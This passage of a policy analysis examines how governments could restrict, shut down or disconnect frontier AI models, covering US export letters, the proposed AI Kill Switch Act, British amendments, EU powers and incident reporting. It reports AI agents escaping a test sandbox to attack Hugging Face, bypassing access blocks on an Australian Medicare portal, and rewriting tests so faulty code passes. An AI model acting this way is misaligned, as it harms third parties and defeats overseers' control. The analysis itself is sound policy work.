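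The treatment of foreign employees also broke with recent practice. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI policy, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted most controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States.

Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the controls on Fable 5, arguing mainly that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and the company called the harm from losing the model "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported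 on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. The court therefore never ruled on whether hosted access is an export, and the department can still argue that it is when restricting another company's model.

### How far the encryption precedent goes

Legion did not argue that the order violated free speech, although that argument had helped defeat earlier export controls on encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle online, but the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that his code was speech protected by the First Amendment (SAN, 2026). President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list in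 November 1996.

In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Bernstein* that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The case ended a few years later without a final appellate ruling. The panel's opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though courts can still find its reasoning persuasive.

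The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected to the licensing procedure because officials could delay publication indefinitely, with no clear standards and no prompt ruling from a judge.

The expression argument applies well to the research papers and source code behind a model, but less well to the weights. Nobody can read a trillion numbers and learn an idea from them, so weights resemble object code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly limited its holding to source code. SAN reports Rozenshtein's view that distributing weights should not receive automatic First Amendment protection. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them would have a better claim than a company that keeps them secret, so the argument is most useful to developers of open-weight models.

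With hosted access, the user receives words, which look much more like speech than a file of numbers does, but it is unsettled whether those words are the developer's speech, the user's or nobody's. Foreigners living in the United States generally have free-speech rights, but the Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens abroad do not have rights under the US Constitution. So the letter's ban on use by foreign residents of the United States was probably its weakest point under the First Amendment.

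The panel's objection to the procedure also fits the Anthropic letter fairly well, because Lutnick set himself no deadline and published no standard for lifting the order. Courts require those safeguards when a licence restricts speech, but a developer would first have to persuade a judge that running a model for customers is speech, which the encryption cases do not establish.

### Export controls as leverage

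In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the government could use export controls on AI companies that did not cooperate with it. Michael also handles the government's relationship with the laboratories as a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. According to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan 2026), he cited the earlier limits on encryption as a precedent, though the way that dispute ended makes it an awkward one. He also said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. Those two hours ended when the letter arrived and do not include the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to comply.

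The objection is that letting officials send private letters to single companies invites coercion. An export control is supposed to keep a technology from particular recipients, but officials could also threaten to impose one to make a company cooperate, and the threat would work just as well if no foreign user posed any risk. A company that receives a private letter also has trouble proving that its rivals were treated better. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was making major policy through such letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone.

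Anthropic's history with the Pentagon makes the worry more concrete. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. When Commerce sent its letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

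A federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the Pentagon's designation on 27 August. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that a divided appeals court in Washington took a view more favourable to the government in a parallel case, and that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear it. Neither case concerned the export letter, so although Lin's ruling is evidence that the Pentagon retaliated, it doesn't prove that another department did.

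Kessler gave the government's answer at the July hearing. He denied that the letter was based on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He said that it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such assessments. He also doubted that more regulation would improve national security. The government has a real case for acting quickly, because if a jailbreak does give strangers a working cyberweapon, it cannot spend months consulting on a rule. Publishing its evidence could also teach others the technique.

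But urgency justifies only the first few days of secrecy. Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in the president's June order. He largely conceded the objection by presenting export control as the penalty for declining a review that the order calls voluntary.

### China and the sale of Manus

China's best-known attempt to keep AI technology from leaving the country concerned the sale of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025. Its founders had built the business in China and moved it to Singapore earlier that year. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology exports and overseas investment. Wang and Gewirtz report in *State control* that China later ordered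 the parties to unwind the acquisition. Such an order can rest on investment law or technology-export law, so the order alone doesn't show that officials treated Manus's know-how as an unlicensed export.

China's technology-export rules define some of the terms that Lutnick's letter left open. The government publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The rules cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so selling a company can count as a transfer. Officials have 30 working days to decide on an initial application. These limits protect companies less than they seem to, because the catalogue's entries are broad and a company is unlikely to beat the central government in court.

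The case also shows how hard it is to tell when know-how has been transferred. Because Manus built its early product partly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, much of its value lay in its software and its engineers' experience. That knowledge arguably left China when the engineers moved to Singapore, months before Meta made its offer. Undoing the purchase can return the shares, but people will keep what they learned while the companies were together. China addresses this problem more bluntly by restricting certain AI researchers' foreign travel, as Wang and Gewirtz note.

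China's review concerned who would own the technology and employ the people behind it, whereas Lutnick's letter concerned who could use a finished product. Officials need to examine only one transaction to apply a rule about ownership. To comply with a rule about use, Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of every customer of a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

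### What a reviewable rule must define

BIS issued a more precise rule in November 2026, though it controls chips and not models. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading limits on American chips by renting them remotely in third countries. The rule measures computing power by *total processing performance*, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Its threshold is 12 million units, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

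| | June letter on Anthropic's models | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Two named models | Advanced chips and servers, by published technical criteria |
| Act | Any export, transfer or release, which the department took to include hosted use | Supplying chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of computing power to a restricted company |
| Recipient | Every foreign national, anywhere, and every destination outside the United States | Companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or certain other countries |
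| End date | None | None, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 |

The rule regulates remote access without treating a remote session as an export. It attaches the licence to the chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and requires a new authorisation if a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted company. This approach doesn't work for a hosted model, because the developer never ships anything to the customer. The November rule also removed the only entry for model weights on the control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had added that entry in January 2025, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. BIS can still write to individual developers, but they now have even less published law to consult.

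A comparable rule for models would first have to define the item it controls. Naming two products leaves it unclear whether the order still applies after the developer retrains and renames one of them. A published threshold of computing power or tested hacking ability would cover successors and competing models. The rule should also address open weights, because the regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone may obtain and pass on. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category in which BIS can list a new technology while it works out a permanent control.

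The *act of transfer* needs several definitions, since copying the weights abroad, letting a foreign employee handle them and answering a customer's question carry very different risks. To deal with distillation, the rule could limit how many answers one customer may collect. It would have to count linked accounts together, as the November rule does with linked data centres, because a laboratory would otherwise split its questions among many accounts. R Street objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a shipment that an inspector can trace. The objection holds for weights that someone has already downloaded, but a developer can cut off access to a hosted model at its own servers, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in an evening.

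The rule should define the restricted *recipients* by the countries, companies or uses that create the danger. A developer could check who owns a business that makes millions of requests without requiring a passport from everyone who uses the model for ordinary tasks, such as help with an essay. The rule should also state whether the developer's foreign staff may continue to work on the model, so that an emergency order does not lock out the people repairing it.

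The *time limit* should apply to both the order and any licence application. Ordinary applications can take up to 90 days under the existing regulations, five times as long as the Anthropic episode lasted. An emergency letter could expire after 14 days unless BIS published its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, without details that would help an attacker. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify the restriction on Fable 5 by 26 June or let it end. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for options between inaction and a shutdown, and publishing the conditions would make such options easier to use.

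An *appeal* has to go to someone who did not make the decision. The regulations allow a company to appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, but the Anthropic letter came from his superior. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the court review that applies to most federal agencies. A company can still claim that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but not that the decision was unreasonable. Congress could let a judge examine the evidence in private and rule within days. It could extend the right to appeal to customers such as Legion, which lost access to a product although nobody had accused it of anything. It could also let the judge finish the case even if the government withdraws the order first.

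## Could a government order an AI system disconnected or shut down?

No American or British statute appears to give the government an express power to order a frontier model shut down. Legislators in both countries have proposed such a power, and the European Commission can already take a model off the EU market. Most of these laws and proposals deal with stopping a model or closing it to customers, and few mention cutting the model's own connections. Anthropic did take two models offline in June 2026, within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, but the letter only required a licence.

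### Which companies and models the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

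A *covered technology* is an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the threshold would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, which falls between the thresholds in the Sanders-Casar and Hawley bills. If the price halved, the threshold would automatically double. The text doesn't specify whether to use prices at the time of training or current prices. If current prices apply, a model could stop being covered while people were still using it.

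A *covered entity* must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offer that technology to third parties through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

The last condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so its developer could fall outside the Act during the months when people understand the model least. If it means all of a company's covered models together, the largest developers would qualify every year. The second reading makes more sense, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

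A developer that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside the Act, because it offers no hosted service. The Act also exempts anyone who operates or offers a covered technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Those updates could correct these problems, but they could also extend the Act to companies Congress did not have in mind.

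### What a company would have to be able to switch off

Within the same 90 days, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output;
- end users' access to the technology;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
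- shut the technology down.

The text does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Shutting down a system might include halting the model's training or disabling the harness and tools around it.

The bill's list does not include cutting the model's own network access, although some summaries of the bill do. A company could therefore comply by building a switch that locks out every customer but leaves the company's internal agents connected to the internet.

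Two other provisions come closer to covering outside connections. When writing the rule, the secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model down, disabling or restricting "a capability", and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. A browser or a command line is arguably a capability. An emergency order "may include" the four listed actions but isn't limited to them, so the secretary could also order a company to cut outside connections. But the company might have no quick way to obey, because nobody had required it to build one.

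The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that the Act would require companies to be able to throttle their systems and would establish the graduated framework, but the bill's text only requires the secretary to consider both. Oddly, the binding rule could come three months before the voluntary standards on how to shut down a model, which the secretary would have 180 days to publish.

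### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a *covered incident* "has occurred"; expecting one would not be enough. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The text, however, mentions a credible risk only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare.

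This limit is weaker than it looks, because three of the four kinds of covered incident need not cause any harm. These are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth kind, unintended conduct, counts only if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

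Models pursue unintended goals fairly often. For example, a coding agent may rewrite a test so that a faulty program passes it. Read literally, the definition would count this as a loss of control if it happened on a customer's computer. The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, and a judge would be unlikely to accept a shutdown over one rewritten test. Still, an official looking for an incident to cite could usually find one.

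The sponsors say their bill also addresses the problems that led the Commerce Department to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The bill doesn't fit that episode well, because the government feared what people might do with a jailbroken model, and such misuse doesn't clearly involve a model pursuing a goal of its own.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Keeping the weights makes a shutdown reversible, and the data lets investigators find out what went wrong.

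### The appeal

The company would have 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the secretary to reconsider it, and the order would remain in force in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would know the result within a week of receiving the order. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order if it filed within 60 days of the order.

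Anthropic had no comparable way to appeal in June, and the rule on silence prevents an official from stalling an appeal by never answering it. But the petition goes to the same official who issued the order, the court has no deadline, and the order has no expiry date. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power, so an urgent request to the judges might be the company's best remedy. Customers have no right to appeal, even if the order closes their business. The secretary would have to report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

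### A model that escapes from a test

Lieu and Moran present their bill partly as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, but the published draft is dated 13 July 2026, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The date weakens the charge, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. It may also explain why the text fits the incident poorly.

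It is unclear whether OpenAI would have been a covered entity. The sponsors' announcement names GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker, but the research prototype that drove the attack earned no revenue. If the Act's three conditions apply to each model separately, the Act would not have bound OpenAI with respect to the prototype. If OpenAI instead qualifies because of the models it sells, its duties extend to everything it runs above the computing threshold. The wording gives this broader reading some support, since the rule would require companies to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which suggests that the company qualifies first and its models are covered as a result.

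The other difficulty is that an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still in a structured test even while they were inside Hugging Face's servers. The government could answer that the test stopped at the sandbox boundary. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, and Hugging Face's production systems were neither controlled nor simulated.

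OpenAI could reply, fairly persuasively, that if a controlled environment is part of what distinguishes red-teaming from other structured testing, then other structured testing may take place without one. The government's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, because a legislature would want to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without excusing harm to people outside it. But a company could quote in court the sponsors' own announcement, which refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue.

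The exclusion probably would not cover the September incident, in which a search agent sent some questions to a public chatbot, because the agent was in training, not in a test. On the broad reading of covered entity, the secretary could therefore have issued an order over an episode that seems to have harmed nobody, yet might have had no power to issue one over the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could remove this anomaly by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

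### Cutting the network, the users or the power

The type of order matters as much as who may issue it. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to turn recordings of consultations into notes, and a company uses the same model to run agents that browse the web.

| Action | What it stops | What continues | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the model's outbound connections | Browsing, messages and attacks on outside systems | Answers to users, if the developer keeps that route open; activity inside the data centre | Customers whose agents need the web |
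| End users' access | Use and misuse by customers | The developer's own agents, including those under test | Every product built on the model |
| Stop inference | Everything the model itself does | Programs that its agents have already left on other machines | Every product built on the model |
| Cut power to a data centre | All computing on the site | Copies of the model elsewhere | Every other customer of the data centre |

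Cutting the outbound connections would disable the company's browsing agents but let the hospital keep its notes. It is the only one of the four measures that targets an escaping agent without stopping the model. The developer has to keep separate routes for users and agents so that engineers can close one without closing the other. An agent that had already taken over a neighbouring machine might still get out through that machine.

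Ending user access is a suitable response to a jailbreak, where the danger comes from customers. It would have achieved nothing in July, because the prototype had no customers. Ending access would also make the hospital lose its notes immediately, unless it could switch to another supplier or the developer kept an earlier model running for it.

Stopping inference would have ended the July attack if someone had ordered it in time, but it can't undo what an agent has already done. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during Anthropic's tests would have stayed in the public registry even if Anthropic had switched the model off a second later. A shutdown order should also require the company to trace and remove what its agents left behind.

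Cutting the power is the bluntest method and may not work well. Data centres have batteries and generators, so an order to the electricity company would not stop the machines quickly, and the government would have to direct its order to the operator instead. Developers usually run a hosted model at several sites and redirect requests when one fails, so closing a single site could leave the model running while taking unrelated customers offline. A sudden loss of power could also erase evidence held in the machines' working memory.

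The number of unrelated customers could be large. In the Hansard debate *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft together hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market. She also said that public bodies, including the tax authority and the health service, are tied to multi-year agreements with the big cloud companies.

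The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses services that depend on an AI system. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when deciding which capabilities to require of companies, but the emergency clause doesn't repeat that duty. An order need only be proportionate to the incident.

### Disconnection in the Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a department that could order an AI system disconnected from the internet. The department's oversight would also cover unreleased models, so this power could plausibly extend to a model being tested. That would make it better suited to the July attack than a power to block customers' access.

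Taking a hosted model "off the internet" could mean at least two things: barring the model's agents from contacting outside systems, or blocking all traffic between the model and the public internet, which would also lock out most users. Which meaning applied would determine whether the hospital kept its service. An enforceable order would have to name the routes to close and state whether the developer may keep a private line open for essential customers or for the engineers repairing the model.

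### The British last-resort clauses

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a British shutdown power in new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, and 11 MPs from several parties sponsored it with him. According to UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy. The power would exist only if ministers chose to make those regulations.

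A minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency". An AI system must cause or contribute to a compromise of a relevant computer system, and the AI system must be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The compromise must also be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister needs only reasonable grounds for believing that these conditions are met.

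This trigger is much narrower than the American one. A model that merely hid something from its monitors would not meet it, nor would the attack on Hugging Face, which took limited data from a company abroad. But a minister could act before the disaster happened, as long as a compromise had already begun.

NC12 also contains safeguards that the American bill lacks. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would hold regular emergency exercises and have to complete a review before reopening. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* stresses that NC12 defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. But the definition appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly government report, so it would not affect when a minister could order a shutdown.

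MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026, and the bill had reached the House of Lords by the next day, according to a UK Parliament list of its versions. The bill did not include NC12, so Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version of the clause, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The Lords version would place duties on AI providers as well as on data centres. It would also extend the definition of an emergency to cover unreleased models running in data centres. NC12 requires the system at fault to be available to the public or to essential services, but under the Lords version it is enough that the system operates from a data centre. If an unreleased model in a British data centre attacked the electricity grid, the minister could order the data centre shut down, but not the model itself, because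 it had not been widely deployed.

The right to go to court is less secure than it appears. Under NC12, the High Court could cancel or vary requirements and award compensation, but only where officials had used their enforcement powers, such as closing premises because they suspected an offence. NC12 provides no such route against the original shutdown direction, although a company could still seek ordinary judicial review. The Lords version has an added subsection on penalties, but the references were not renumbered, so the clause grants the right to a court hearing when ministers use powers under a subsection that contains none. Peers could easily correct this mistake, but it affects the main protection for the companies concerned.

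### The British government's answer

The UK government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system were available or developed elsewhere. That is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop an attack launched from abroad, but it is weaker for a model that runs in a London data centre or controls equipment for a British water company, because a British order could stop that particular use.

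Ministers then moved some way towards the campaigners but did not accept a shutdown power. On 12 October they announced that they would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, and that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, by the commentator Elle Smith (2026), describes a new government clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such inspections may show officials that a model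 is dangerous, but they do not shut it down.

Other government amendments come closer to a disconnection order, although they don't mention AI. Under UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could direct a specified organisation, such as a provider of an essential service, to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove or disable them. They would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a risk to national security. The supplier would not have to be British. A minister could therefore tell a power company to disconnect an American AI agent from its network without ordering the developer to do anything.

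This approach avoids the problem of jurisdiction, because the government gives its order to the customer. It also limits the damage, since other customers keep their service. But it doesn't protect against an agent that attacks from outside, because the victim isn't using the supplier's product. Ministers could also keep a direction secret, which might leave other customers unaware of the same danger.

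Neither last-resort clause appears to have entered the bill by December 2026. Peers can't vote in Grand Committee, where a single objection blocks an amendment, so the government's opposition was enough to stop the clause there. Supporters can try again at a later stage, when the Lords can vote, but the Commons could then remove the clause. Sobel is planning a separate AI Security Bill, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

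### The European Commission's power over the market

The European Commission has had a related power since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before making a request, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding.

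The Commission can use this power without waiting for deaths or a loss of control. For example, it could restrict a model whose provider had failed to assess a serious risk. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, so the Commission would have had little power over OpenAI's prototype in July.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would not disconnect it. The developer would have to stop supplying it to European customers, but the model could keep running in Virginia, and its agents could still reach websites in France. A recall would have little effect on models whose weights are publicly available. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it.

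### The case against a kill switch, and the replies

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view, because nobody knew whose agents were responsible until a week after it ended. Until then, the secretary would not have known which company to give the order to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, points out that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. This is the better argument for the bill, because in a fast incident the duty to maintain a shutdown switch would probably do more good than the power to order its use. A company that has built and tested a switch can use it within minutes, without waiting for three senior officials to confer.

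Thierer also expects regulation to create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network and another supporter, says developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to exceed the minimum, but the market might then produce reliable switches without a law. The summer's incidents suggest it had not yet produced reliable containment, and Thierer offers no evidence that companies were competing hard on this point. A poorly chosen minimum could still do harm. For example, a rule that listed only inference and user access might lead companies to neglect the network.

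The danger of misuse is more serious. Thierer calls a mandated switch over an information system "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it, and he raises First Amendment concerns. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because it would have concentrated control over speech in government hands. Lieu answers that the government has already shut models down by "awkwardly" using an export law, and that it needs clear authority and a clear process. He has a point, since the Commerce Department's letter gave Anthropic fewer protections than his bill would. But his bill would not repeal the export powers, so an administration could use whichever was more convenient. The bill also defines loss of control loosely and sets no expiry date, so the secretary could keep a disfavoured company's product off the market for weeks before a court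 ruled.

The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll does not show that voters would trust a cabinet secretary to decide when to use it.

Attackers could also target a shutdown switch. During the June debate, the MP who chairs Parliament's national security committee told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have disabled whole transport networks. An attacker who could forge a shutdown order might disable every service built on a model. NC12 partly addresses this risk by requiring secure communication channels and regular exercises. Under the American bill, the government would send the company a shutdown order rather than operate a switch itself, and the company's staff could check that the order was genuine before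 acting on it. This is safer than a switch the government operates remotely, but it depends on the company's willingness to obey.

Thierer's last objection, which resembles the British government's, is that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a mandatory switch could burden American companies without removing the danger. Clement-Jones replies that Britain needs a "vital safety net" to halt a runaway system before it compromises critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company, told the same publication that a switch would solve only half the problem while Britain relied on foreign technology. Civo has an interest in this argument because it sells the domestic alternative, but the June episode supports it. British users lost Fable 5 because of a decision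 made in Washington, and a British power to switch models off would not have restored their access.

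## How would a regulator detect and punish a breach?

A regulator can enforce a limit on an AI system's connections only if it finds out about breaches. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and officials in the United States, Britain and Australia appear to have no routine right to examine it. Australia's government learned that an AI agent had been inside one of its websites when the developer emailed it almost three months later.

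### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it reached the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent got past repeated access blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials are not aware of it reaching any personal Medicare information.

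*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The delay between the breach and the email was 83 days. The figure of 84 comes from counting from the Californian date to the Australian one.

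According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the email went to a low-level public inbox, and the prime minister's office didn't know for another nine days. A reporting law should therefore name the office that receives reports and require it to be staffed at night.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

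The AI Kill Switch Act, the American bill on emergency shutdowns, would require a company to report a covered incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI was aware of the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email. The bill would have shortened the delay from 83 days to 69 at most, but it would not have affected the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, so the US government could have received the report before the Australian government knew about the breach.

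The bill does not specify whose awareness counts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention the breach. Kwon said that Altman did not know about it then, although others in the company did, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. If the clock started only when the chief executive found out, a company could delay it by not telling him. A law should treat a company as aware once any employee or contractor responsible for security or testing knows.

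A reporting deadline that runs from when a company learns of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for one. Information Age reports that OpenAI is now searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using some 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A company that skipped the search would save that money and never miss a reporting deadline. Congress could fix this by adding a deadline for the search. If developers had to check an agent's outside activity within 14 days and report within another 15, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 18 July.

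It is also doubtful that the incident would have counted as a loss of control. OpenAI could argue that the agent pursued the goal it was given, though by means nobody wanted. The government could answer that the bill's definition includes disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context", but it is debatable whether a health statistics website qualifies. The exclusion for structured testing is probably less of an obstacle, because the breach happened during training, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

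Existing rules have similar gaps. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But most of its categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach involved none of these. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. A signatory in OpenAI's position would have had to report by 17 August if the code covered an unreleased model's intrusion into a computer outside the EU.

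### What Australia has proposed since

The inquiry sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. The inquiry's Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair asked for independent audits with access to company systems and for clear deadlines for reporting incidents. UA.News reports that they also wanted companies that train models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, early access to new ones.

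On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting that recommendation creates no duty to report, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no reporting rule or start date. The government did not release the review's findings.

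It did announce a new AI safety regulator. UA.News, relaying The Guardian, lists six duties under consideration for AI companies:

- keep safety controls in place throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government of incidents quickly;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond to updates in standards and rules.

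The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer could be guilty if a model it built did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia already has an offence of this type for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. It suits accidental breaches because the case would be about the company's precautions, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended an attack. Its weakness is that a court would have to decide what counts as "reasonable", including how good a sandbox had to be.

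Existing criminal law has barely been tested. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation is poor evidence that the breach was lawful.

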